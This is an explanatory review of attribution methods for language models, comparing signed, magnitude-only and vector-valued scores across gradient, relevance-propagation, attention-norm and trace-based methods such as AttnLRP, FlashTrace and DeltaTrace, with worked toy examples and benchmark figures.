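# Signed, magnitude-only and vector-valued attribution in language models: what each hides about model behavior

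## Background: three forms an attribution score can take

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input, or each part of a model, contributed to one output. For a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", high scores might go to the word "Colosseum", or to a handful of components inside the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task as dividing a single prediction into contributions, usually one real number per input feature. Researchers use these scores to debug failures, look for biases and find the mechanism behind a behavior.

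Attribution scores take three forms. Signed scores are positive for items that push the output up and negative for items that push it down. Magnitude-only scores are never negative and show only the size of the effect. Vector-valued scores keep a component's full output instead of reducing it to one number. The difference matters because the parts of a language model often push the output in opposite directions.

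### How a transformer predicts a token

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each one, called its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

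Attention heads and feed-forward networks add vectors to the stream. An attention head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. A feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. After the last layer, the model projects the stream onto one output direction per vocabulary token. This gives each candidate next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

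As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the residual stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. Since the projection to logits is linear, a token's logit is a sum as well:

logit of token t = sum over components of (vector the component wrote) · (output direction of t)

Each term in the sum is a signed number called the component's direct logit attribution. Transformers rescale the residual stream before converting it to logits, and the scale depends on all the components together. To keep the terms separate, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) fixes the scale at its value in the actual run, as most methods do.

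The terms in this sum can have opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up room in the residual stream by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing its negative. Such a component can have a large effect on the stream and still lower the score of the token the model chooses.

### Target scores, reference inputs and ablation

An attribution explains one number, the target score. The simplest choice is a single logit, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a component that does this can look helpful without affecting the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. In their example, a prompt introduces John and Mary, names John again as the giver of some milk, and stops before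 naming the recipient. The target score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to this difference, whatever the rest of the model does. For longer outputs, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the log-probability of an entire stored response, including its reasoning.

A contribution must also be measured against a reference input. Liang and colleagues run the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens under study masked with an end-of-sequence marker. They divide the difference in target score among the masked tokens, so the signed contributions add up to exactly that difference.

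Changing the reference changes the scores, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey show this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). They apply integrated gradients, a method that adds up the function's slope along a straight line from the reference to the input. With (0, 0) as the reference, each variable gets ½. With (1, 0), the first variable gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changed. Both results are correct, since each explains the change from a different reference.

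The effect can be large in language models. *XU-RS* (2026) applies attribution to the width of a model's uncertainty range and reports one synthetic question in which an eight-token clue decides between two plausible answers. The clue received 2.07% of the total attribution magnitude with ordinary training prompts as references, and 52.59% with a matched prompt as the reference. The increase is weak evidence about whether the model relied on the clue, because the matched prompt gives zero attribution to every token it shares with the original and so removes most of what the other tokens contributed to the total.

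Ablation measures a component's contribution by replacing its output and recording how the target score changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using output from another prompt in most cases. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" while the model processes "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence type the same, whereas zeroing a component disturbs everything it carries. Later components read the altered stream and may partly restore the output, an effect known as self-repair, so no form of ablation simply subtracts a component's contribution.

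### The sign convention

In this report, a positive attribution score means that the item supports the target score in the intact model, and a negative one means that the item opposes it. For an ablation, the attribution score is the target score in the intact model minus the target score after ablation, so a component has a positive attribution score if removing it lowers the target score.

Chen and colleagues distinguish what a component contributes during the actual computation in the intact model from what would happen without it. They found that the two differed in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed. Components in its first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task under study, so they behaved like a constant offset. Components that earlier experiments had causally linked to the task received much less credit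 on prompts without it.

### The deletion test

The usual check on a set of attribution scores is to remove the highest-scoring items and measure how far the target score falls. If the ranking is good, removing these items should lower the target score much more than removing random items does.

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes a model that builds its predictions from a weighted sum of several "sense" vectors per word, where the weights may be negative. Removing the ten highest-ranked pairs of sense and position lowered the target token's log-probability by 3.7 nats, which cuts its probability about fortyfold. Removing ten random pairs lowered it by 0.01 nats. The paper also compares each item's attributed contribution with the change after its removal. The two agreed to numerical precision in versions of the model where the route from item to logit is linear. In versions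 with a feed-forward network on that route, the median contribution was off by 43–48%, but the ranking was still roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.77–0.82.

A reverse test removes the lowest-ranked items, and little should change. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) reports both tests, calling them comprehensiveness (removing the top) and sufficiency (removing the bottom).

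A good result on these tests is weak evidence that a method gets its signs right. Chen and colleagues deleted tokens from 300 sentences, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and measured the area between the two probability curves, where a larger area is better. Their own signed method scored 0.085 and a random ranking scored −0.001. Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, although its token scores are never negative and don't depend on which output token is explained. Two other signed methods scored 0.066 and 0.049. A signed ranking should have an advantage, because deleting its lowest-ranked tokens first removes those that oppose the output and should raise the output's probability. That advantage seems to be small in ordinary text, perhaps because few tokens strongly oppose the next word.

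### An example with three components

To see what each form of score keeps, suppose three components write to a toy residual stream with only two dimensions, and the target token's output direction is (1, 0). The token's logit is then the sum of the first coordinates of their outputs, 3 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 1.

| Component | Vector | Signed contribution | Norm (length) | Logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
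| A | (3, 1) | +3 | 3.16 | −2 |
| B | (−2.5, 0) | −2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | (0.5, 4) | +0.5 | 4.03 | 0.5 |

A ranking by norm puts C first, although C barely moves the logit, because nearly all of C's length lies along the second axis, which doesn't affect this token's logit. Removing B raises the logit from 1 to 3.5, although anyone who read the norms as importance would take B for a somewhat weaker supporter than A and expect the logit to fall. The signed contributions predict the effects of all three removals exactly, but only because no later component in this toy example reacts to the change.

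Signed scores also hide information when they are summed. The net of 1 would look the same if a single component had written 1 and nothing had opposed it. The conflict between A and B is visible in the list of signed contributions but not in their total.

The vectors also allow a change of target. Suppose a rival token has the output direction (0, 1). The logit difference between the two tokens then corresponds to the direction (1, −1), and the contributions become +2 for A, −2.5 for B and −3.5 for C. Component C slightly raised the first token's logit, but it reduces that token's lead over the rival more than any other component does. This can't be calculated from the first set of signed scores or from the norms. However, vectors take more space to store, since each component in GPT-2 small writes 768 numbers at each position, and they give no ranking until someone picks a direction.

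### Three steps at which a sign can disappear

An attribution calculation can lose the sign when the researcher chooses how to measure the output, reduces a vector to a single number, or combines many contributions into a total.

The sign is lost at the output when the change there is measured without a direction. The usual measure of this kind is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is never negative. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide which connections in a model to keep. Suppose the toy vocabulary contains only the two tokens above. The first token then has a probability of 1.8%. Removing B raises it to 18.2%, and removing A lowers it to 0.25%. The divergences from the original distribution are 0.138 and 0.020. Both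 are positive, even though the first removal made the token more likely and the second made it less likely.

A good reason to accept this loss is that a divergence penalizes deviations in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some attention heads consistently hurt performance on a task. An analysis that finds half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can therefore match the full model's score and look complete. A divergence detects the omission, but it also registers changes that nobody cares about. Heimersheim and Nanda call the underlying difficulty unsolved.

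Measuring effects in probability preserves their direction but distorts their size. In the toy example, A contributes more to the logit than B does (3 against 2.5 in absolute terms), yet removing A changes the token's probability by only 1.6 percentage points, while removing B changes it by 16.4. Removing A has little effect because the token is already unlikely, so its probability can't fall much further. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that measuring output by probability can overlook negative components in certain settings.

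Reducing a vector to its norm loses the sign even when the output measure is sound. Cunningham and Cirone explain the geometry for attention, where a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors. Each vector's contribution depends on its weight, its length and its alignment with the total. Vectors that point the same way reinforce each other and vectors that point in opposite ways cancel, but the norm reflects only weight and length, not alignment. Norm-based scores are still in use. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) starts from a directional notion of a neuron's contribution, but as a proxy it computes the size of the activation times the length of the neuron's output vector, divided by the length of the layer's whole output. The paper states that this proxy preserves neither sign nor direction.

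Gradients raise the same problem, because they yield one number per dimension of a word's embedding, and these numbers have to be combined. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tried the norm in a preliminary study, found it much worse than the signed product of gradient and input, and dropped it.

The sign can last be lost when computing the total, if someone takes absolute values before summing. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across eighteen models, the contributions pushing against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. A single prediction seemed to rest on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the absolute total, but on dozens when measured against the net.

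Absolute values make sense when the question is how much the output will move in either direction, and Cunningham and Cirone themselves rank tokens by the absolute value of their signed score in the deletion tests. But the sum of absolute values is not a stable total, because it depends on how finely one divides the model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) calls this sum the gross contribution and measures cancellation by its ratio to the size of the net contribution. In image classifiers with ten classes, going from single connections to complete paths through the network left each neuron's net contribution unchanged and roughly tripled the ratio. In the toy example, the gross total is 6 and the net is 1. If component A turned out to consist of two parts contributing +5 and −2, the gross total would rise to 10 and the net would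 still be 1.

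## Turning gradients into token scores: norms, dot products and finite differences

The gradient of the target score is an efficient starting point for scoring input tokens, because one backward pass computes it for every token at once. Let F be the target score and xᵢ the embedding of token i, which has d numbers. The gradient gᵢ also has d numbers, each the slope of F along one dimension of the embedding. Whether the token's score has a sign depends on how a researcher reduces these d numbers to one.

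### Sensitivity and contribution

Three reductions are common:

- L1 norm: |gᵢ₁| + |gᵢ₂| + … + |gᵢd|
- L2 norm: √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢd²)
- Gradient times input, a dot product: gᵢ · xᵢ = gᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … + gᵢdxᵢd

The norms measure how sensitive F is to the embedding. If the embedding changes by a small vector δ, F changes by about gᵢ · δ. Among all changes of length r, the largest increase in F is about r times the L2 norm of gᵢ. If each coordinate can instead move by up to r, the largest increase is about r times the L1 norm. A norm can't be negative, because any small step that lowers F has an opposite step that raises it. Explaining −F instead of F gives the same norm, so in a two-way classifier a word gets the same score whichever label is explained.

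Gradient times input, gᵢ · xᵢ, estimates how much F changes when the embedding goes from a vector of zeros to its actual value, xᵢ. If F were linear, the estimate would be exact. A positive score is an estimated increase in F, and a negative score is an estimated decrease.

This sum can be zero even for a token that matters. Suppose F = x₁ − 2x₂ and the token's embedding is (2, 1). The gradient is (1, −2), so the two products are +2 and −2, and gradient times input gives 0. The gradient's L2 norm is 2.24. Swapping in a word with the embedding (2, 0) would raise F from 0 to 2, so the output depends on which word is there. The zero is still correct as a comparison with a vector of zeros, which would give the same F as the actual word.

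Normalization can produce zeros for a different reason. Many models rescale a vector to a standard size before using it, so shrinking an embedding has almost no effect until it is nearly zero. The slope in that direction is therefore almost zero, however much the word affects the output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, report that a linear approximation of a common normalization layer, taken at the actual input, leaves about 99% of the score unassigned to any input.

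### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Gradients also miss contributions where the function is flat. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings, u = 3 and v = 1. A neuron computes a = u − v and outputs h = min(a, 1), and the target score is F = 4h. Here a = 2, above the neuron's ceiling of 1, so a small change in either embedding has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, as are their norms and their dot products with the embeddings, although F would fall from 4 to 0 if both embeddings were set to zero.

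Integrated gradients avoids this, because it uses slopes from the whole path between a reference input b and the actual input x:

score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ at m evenly spaced points between b and x)

As m grows, the sum of the token scores approaches F(x) − F(b). In the example, with zeros as the reference, a rises from 0 to 2. The slope of F with respect to a is 4 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so it averages 2. Token u gets 2 × 3 = 6 and token v gets 2 × (−1) = −2. The total is 4, which equals F(x) − F(b).

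Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, reaches signed scores without a path. It starts with the target score as the total "relevance" and hands it back one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. If output j is zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ and has relevance Rⱼ, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

with a small constant added to zⱼ to prevent division by zero. In the example, the output h starts with a relevance of 4, which passes unchanged to a. Since a = 3 − 1 = 2, token u gets 3/2 of the 4 and token v gets −1/2 of it. These are again 6 and −2.

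If LRP linearized every step at the actual input, it would reduce to gradient times input, so its advantage comes from its special rules for nonlinear steps. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. It passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, splits it equally between the two factors of a product (such as an attention weight and the vector it multiplies), and treats the divisor in a normalization layer as a constant. The last rule avoids the 99% loss. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains LRP's underlying principle that contributions in every layer sum to the prediction's logit. AttnLRP relaxes this at the softmax inside attention, where a constant term absorbs some of the relevance.

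Achtibat and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 2-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023, using the area between two deletion curves as the score (larger is better). For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input only 0.18, barely better than random. They attribute the low scores to noise, since gradients in deep networks fluctuate sharply with small changes in the input. A method that multiplies attention weights by gradients and keeps only positive values scored 9.79, far above integrated gradients, even though it discards opposing evidence. On this test, ranking tokens reliably therefore mattered more than giving them signs.

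Some papers compute signed attributions and then discard the sign. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to forecasting models, computed as the input times a modified gradient, and then averages the absolute values over many samples. This suits its purpose of finding which variables influence a forecast at all. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* keeps some information about sign. It applies integrated gradients to the tokens of a model's written reasoning and summarizes each segment with two numbers, one for overall magnitude and one for consistency of direction.

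### Norms against dot products, 2020 to 2022

The choice of reduction can reverse a token's rank. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes a film-review example in which, for the same model and prediction, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score of all tokens from the L2 norm and the lowest from gradient times input. Integrated gradients puts it in the middle.

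In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared ways of reducing gradients to token scores on three classification tasks and three architectures, including BERT. They multiplied gradient and input dimension by dimension, then took either the L2 norm or the average of the products. They combined five measures into one score between 0 and 1. The measures included agreement with the words that human annotators had marked as relevant, and the loss of performance when the top-ranked words were masked.

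The norm scored higher than the average in all nine combinations of task and architecture. With BERT on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the norm scored 0.796 and the average 0.364. On film reviews the average scored 0.432, below the 0.517 for random scores. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But the average is the dot product divided by d, and dividing by a constant can't change a ranking. The low scores more likely come from positive and negative products canceling within a token, or from the test itself, since the annotators marked words as relevant without saying in which direction. The results differed on the only measure that compared a token's scores across classes, which used them to predict the model's confidence. Masking methods did best on it overall, and the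 average did comparatively well for one architecture, a convolutional network.

To test attribution methods, Bastings and colleagues planted special tokens in some of the training texts and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version the label depended on a single token, and in a harder one it depended on the order of two tokens. The trained models classified new texts with planted tokens almost perfectly, whereas models trained on the original data scored 50%. The first group of models must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a good attribution method should rank those tokens at the top.

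For BERT, the L2 norm did this with a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for gradient times input. For LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time, gradient times input beat the L2 norm on seven of the nine combinations and tied on one. For example, on texts labeled for toxicity with a single planted token, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 and the L2 norm had 0.37.

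Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which would help explain why the norm does well there. The dot product may do badly because BERT normalizes each token's embedding before the first layer. In BERT, integrated gradients with zeros as the reference had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases, which fits this explanation. If scaling an embedding down leaves its normalized version almost unchanged, the gradients along the path from zero add hardly any information to the gradient at the input itself.

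The planted tokens always support the label, so a method can do well on this test by finding influential tokens, and correctly giving other tokens negative scores doesn't improve its result. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results with a version in which the planted tokens contradicted the text's original label, so that much of the remaining text presumably opposed the prediction.

Ding and Koehn did need signed scores, because of how they built their test. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a language model should continue with "are". The plural "companies" is a cue for "are", while "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors, singular nouns that could lead the model to predict "is". Ding and Koehn replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural. (Two of their four test sets used the gender of a pronoun instead.) When the model predicts the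 right form, an attribution method passes if its highest-scoring cue scores above its highest-scoring attractor. When the model predicts the wrong form, the attractor must score higher. Ding and Koehn argue that a norm suits this test poorly, since attractors should get large negative scores when the model is right.

Their results support dropping the norm less clearly than their description of it as "much worse" suggests. With the plain gradient, the norm passed more often than the dot product (gradient times input) on all four test sets for an LSTM, on three for a related recurrent network and on one for a transformer. The dot product passed more often in all twelve comparisons only with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input (30 here). With SmoothGrad, the transformer's pass rate on one of the pronoun sets was 99.4% for the dot product and 43.7% for the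 norm.

For the LSTM on one set of artificial sentences, the norm with SmoothGrad passed 27% of the time when the model chose the right verb form and 96% when it chose the wrong one. A rule that always picks the nearest noun would score 14% and 86%, so the norm seems to have favored recent nouns over relevant ones. The dot product passed 95% of the time in both cases. This is good evidence that its sign carries information, but the test only compares two scores. A method can pass even when the attractor has a small positive score, so the test doesn't show whether opposing words get scores below zero.

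### FlashTrace: magnitude scores for long reasoning

Reasoning models complicate token attribution because their answers depend directly on text they have just written and only indirectly on the prompt. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that can reason before answering. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. AttnLRP ranked 26% of the key prompt tokens in its top tenth when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when the model reasoned first.

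Their own method, FlashTrace, scores how much of a token's representation reaches the text under study. If y is the vector at the target position and z is the part of it that came from some source, the score is

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm. This is the amount by which y would shrink without z, with negative values set to zero. FlashTrace treats a long answer as one target by adding up its vectors, and then traces backward in hops. The scores that the reasoning tokens receive in the first hop become their weights as targets in the second, which lets credit flow on to the prompt. At a target length of 5,000 tokens this took less than 20 seconds, against more than 38 minutes for the fastest earlier method.

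The score is magnitude-only, and it compares z with the whole vector y instead of with an output direction. In the earlier toy example, component A wrote (3, 1), B wrote (−2.5, 0) and C wrote (0.5, 4), so y = (1, 5) and its L1 norm is 6. Removing C leaves a norm of 1.5, so C scores 4.5. Removing B increases the norm to 8.5, so B scores 0. Removing A leaves (−2, 4), whose norm is again 6, so A also scores 0, although it supports the target token more than any other component. Pan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of information passed along, and rely on deletion tests to show that it predicts causal importance.

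On a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, FlashTrace scored 0.033 and AttnLRP 0.155 on RISE, a deletion measure where lower is better. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found a smaller gap in models that reason about images, with deletion scores of 0.154 and 0.189 on a set of visual mathematics problems.

AttnLRP's results depend heavily on how researchers apply it, though. One task asks the model to follow a variable through a chain of four assignments. Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP ranked 23% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while FlashTrace ranked 76% there. When Liang and colleagues attributed only the answer and ranked only tokens from the passage, the figures were 71% for AttnLRP and 68% for FlashTrace. Much of AttnLRP's apparent weakness on this task may therefore come from the choice of which tokens to explain and which to rank.

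### How RISE and MAS work

Both measures are versions of the deletion test. Liang and colleagues mask the prompt in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and record the log-probability of the whole stored response after each step. They then rescale these values so that the full prompt counts as 1 and the fully masked prompt as 0. RISE is the area under this curve. A low value means that the response lost most of its probability early.

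MAS (magnitude aligned scoring) also measures whether the sizes of the scores are right. At each step it compares the rescaled log-probability with the share of total attribution held by the tokens still unmasked, and adds the gap to the curve as a penalty. If the tokens masked so far hold 60% of the attribution, the rescaled log-probability should have fallen to about 0.4.

### DeltaTrace: slopes between two runs

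DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, brings signs back to this setting. As the background section described, it takes the difference in log-probability between an original and a masked run, here called ΔF, and divides it among the masked tokens. An ordinary gradient is the slope of a tangent, which describes tiny changes around the original input, and masking a token is not a tiny change. DeltaTrace therefore replaces tangents with secants, the straight lines between the values from the two runs. The calculation has four steps:

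1. Run the model on both prompts and keep the internal values.
2. For each operation, find slopes that turn the differences in its inputs into exactly the observed difference in its output. For an activation function with input a and output h, the slope is (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀), where 1 marks the original run and 0 the masked one. If the input is the same in both runs, use the ordinary derivative.
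3. Start with a slope of 1 at the target score and multiply backward through the network, as in ordinary backpropagation, until every input embedding has a vector of slopes mᵢ.
4. Score each token as Aᵢ = mᵢ · (original embedding − mask embedding).

The scores add up to ΔF because every operation accounts for its output difference exactly. The earlier neuron with a ceiling shows how this method differs from using a gradient. With zeros in place of the mask embedding, a goes from 0 to 2 and h from 0 to 1, so the secant slope is ½, whereas the tangent slope is 0. Multiplying ½ by the 4 in F = 4h gives 2, and the tokens get scores of 6 and −2. Integrated gradients gave the same result here, but it needs gradients at many points along the path, while DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass.

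Products are harder to handle because masking can change both factors at once. Suppose an attention weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a difference of 1.6. Tangent slopes at the original input would predict 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4, which is too large. DeltaTrace instead uses the averages of the two runs. The average weight times the change in value is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the average value times the change in weight is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which add up to the actual difference of 1.6.

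Softmax couples all the attention weights in a row, since one can grow only if others shrink. DeltaTrace propagates this coupling backward using the logarithmic mean of each weight's two values, (p₁ − p₀) / (ln p₁ − ln p₀), so a token can get credit for redirecting attention. FlashTrace treats the attention weights as fixed and credits only what flows through them. The difference matters for a phrase like "the author of the play" in a question, which adds no candidate answer but determines which name in the passage the model should pick.

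### DeltaTrace's results

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 stored responses from Qwen3-8B, the same set that the FlashTrace researchers had released. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The table gives RISE for seven of the tasks, along with recall, the percentage of annotated evidence found within a fixed budget of top-ranked tokens. (For HotpotQA, recall is the percentage of questions for which a method found every supporting fact.)

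| Task | RISE: AttnLRP | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace | Recall: AttnLRP | Recall: FlashTrace | Recall: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.3684 | 0.3487 | 0.2321 | – | – | – |
| MoreHopQA (multi-step questions) | 0.2857 | 0.1281 | 0.0703 | – | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.1548 | 0.0331 | 0.0275 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 85.42 |
| One key, 8 values | 0.2852 | 0.1828 | 0.1159 | 15.88 | 19.52 | 25.19 |
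| 2 keys | 0.1955 | 0.0682 | 0.0723 | 21.49 | 46.32 | 67.24 |
| 4 keys | 0.2628 | 0.1134 | 0.1448 | 20.42 | 39.58 | 47.16 |
| 8 keys | 0.3766 | 0.3519 | 0.4286 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 13.59 |

The last three rows are the multi-query tasks, in which the model has to look up several keys in a long text full of distractors. FlashTrace has the lowest (best) RISE on all three, and with eight keys DeltaTrace is also worse than AttnLRP. DeltaTrace's MAS is worse than FlashTrace's with four keys (0.2011 against 0.1937) and much worse with eight (0.6047 against 0.4271). Yet DeltaTrace finds more of the annotated evidence on all three tasks. Recall can rank the methods differently because it counts only the sentences that contain the requested keys and values, whereas RISE depends on anything in the prompt that makes the full response likely, including its reasoning.

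The pattern held for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that replaces some of its attention layers with a recurrent memory. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12. Three of the four tasks where its RISE was higher were again the multi-query tasks. The two methods took about the same time in a comparison on 16 examples, so running time doesn't explain the differences.

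These results are weak evidence about whether DeltaTrace's negative scores are correct. The recall and MAS tests first set all negative scores to zero, so a version of DeltaTrace that replaced its negative scores with zeros would get identical results. RISE uses the signed scores only to rank the tokens, so adding a large enough constant to every score would make them all positive and leave RISE unchanged.

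RISE's curve processing also hides the clearest sign that a token opposes the response, which is that masking the token makes the response more likely. Suppose the response's log-probability is −10 with the full prompt and −30 with everything masked. If masking an opposing token raised it to −8, the rescaled value would be 1.1, which the evaluator clips to 1. The evaluator also replaces each value with the lowest one so far, which removes any later rise. Putting opposing tokens last can still improve RISE a little, since the response then loses probability sooner, but a method that scored those tokens near zero would get most of the same benefit.

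For the negative scores, Liang and colleagues give a few annotated examples, such as a passage that mentions both William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. A more direct test would be to mask the tokens with the most negative scores and check whether the response becomes more likely. Even an exact method could fail this test on individual tokens, because DeltaTrace divides the effect of masking all the chosen tokens together. In the example with the ceiling, v has a score of −2, but masking v alone raises a from 2 to 3 and leaves F at 4.

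## Attention: from weights to norms to signed projections

Attention is the only operation through which the tokens in a transformer exchange information, so attention weights are an obvious candidate for token scores. But they can't show opposition, because the softmax function that produces them never returns a negative number. (Differential attention, a variant that subtracts one set of weights from another, is an exception.) At position i, a head outputs

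oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is token j's value vector, the vector that the head computes from that token and writes to the residual stream in proportion to the weight. If two tokens pull the output in opposite directions, the conflict must come from their value vectors.

### Weight, norm and signed projection

Suppose a head attends to three tokens in a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream:

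| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Norm | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | (4, 2) | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.34 | +1.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | (4, −6) | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.72 | +0.4 |

The weighted vectors add up to (1, 0). The first token has the largest weight but the smallest norm, and its negative share means that its weighted vector has a component opposite to the output.

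Reading weights as importance assumes that value vectors have similar lengths and directions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that the lengths differ systematically. They scored each token by the norm of its weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼvⱼ‖, in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separator tokens, which mark the end of a paragraph, received very large weights but had short value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators barely affects BERT's predictions. BERT also seems to discount common words through the length of their value vectors, since a word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with length but only 0.06 with weight.

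Norms also did better than weights at matching German words to English words in a translation model. The error rate against human word alignments fell from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. However, this task only requires identifying the source word most strongly connected to a target word, so a method can do well without distinguishing supporting from opposing contributions.

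A year later, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the two operations that follow attention in BERT. The residual connection adds the token's previous vector to the attention output, and layer normalization rescales the sum. If the scale is fixed at its actual value, as in direct logit attribution, the normalized parts still add up. This gives one vector for what a token receives from its context and another for what it keeps of itself. The context's share is the norm of the context vector divided by the sum of the two norms.

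On this measure, the context's share in BERT-base fell from 97.1% with attention weights alone to 85.2% with norms, then to 22.3% after adding the residual connection and 18.8% after also adding normalization. Attention therefore changes a token's vector much less at each layer than one would infer from the weights. But the share depends only on the norms of the two vectors, so it would be the same if the context's vector pointed against the token's own.

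Cunningham and Cirone add direction by projecting each weighted vector onto the head's output. Their score, the contribution weight, is

cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · αᵢⱼvⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The first factor is the attention weight, the second is the value vector's length relative to the output, and the third is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). The contributions sum to one because the weighted vectors sum to the output:

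Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖² = (oᵢ · oᵢ) / ‖oᵢ‖² = 1

To compare heads, Cunningham and Cirone instead project onto the output of the whole attention layer, so the contributions sum to one across all heads and tokens together.

These shares are hard to interpret when vectors nearly cancel. If the first token's value vector in the example were (−2, 0), the output would shrink to (0.4, 0) and the shares would become −3, +3 and +1. The second token's share would rise from 1.2 to 3 even though its weighted vector hadn't changed.

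The sign is also relative to the head's output, not to a target score. If the target token's output direction is (−1, 0), the head lowers the target's logit by 1, and only the first of the three tokens, whose share is negative, supports the target. A positive contribution weight therefore isn't evidence that a token supports the model's prediction.

### Does alignment improve the ranking?

Cunningham and Cirone ran removal tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In all four models, removing the tokens that contribution weights ranked highest did more damage than removing those ranked highest by attention weights or two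 norm-based scores, and removing the tokens they ranked lowest did less. Adding the cosine improved the results more than adding the norm. The advantage shrank when the researchers ranked tokens across all layers together instead of layer by layer.

These tests support using alignment, since they show that the norm overstates the importance of a long value vector at right angles to the output. They are not evidence for using the signs, because ranking by absolute value treats a share of −0.6 the same as one of +0.6.

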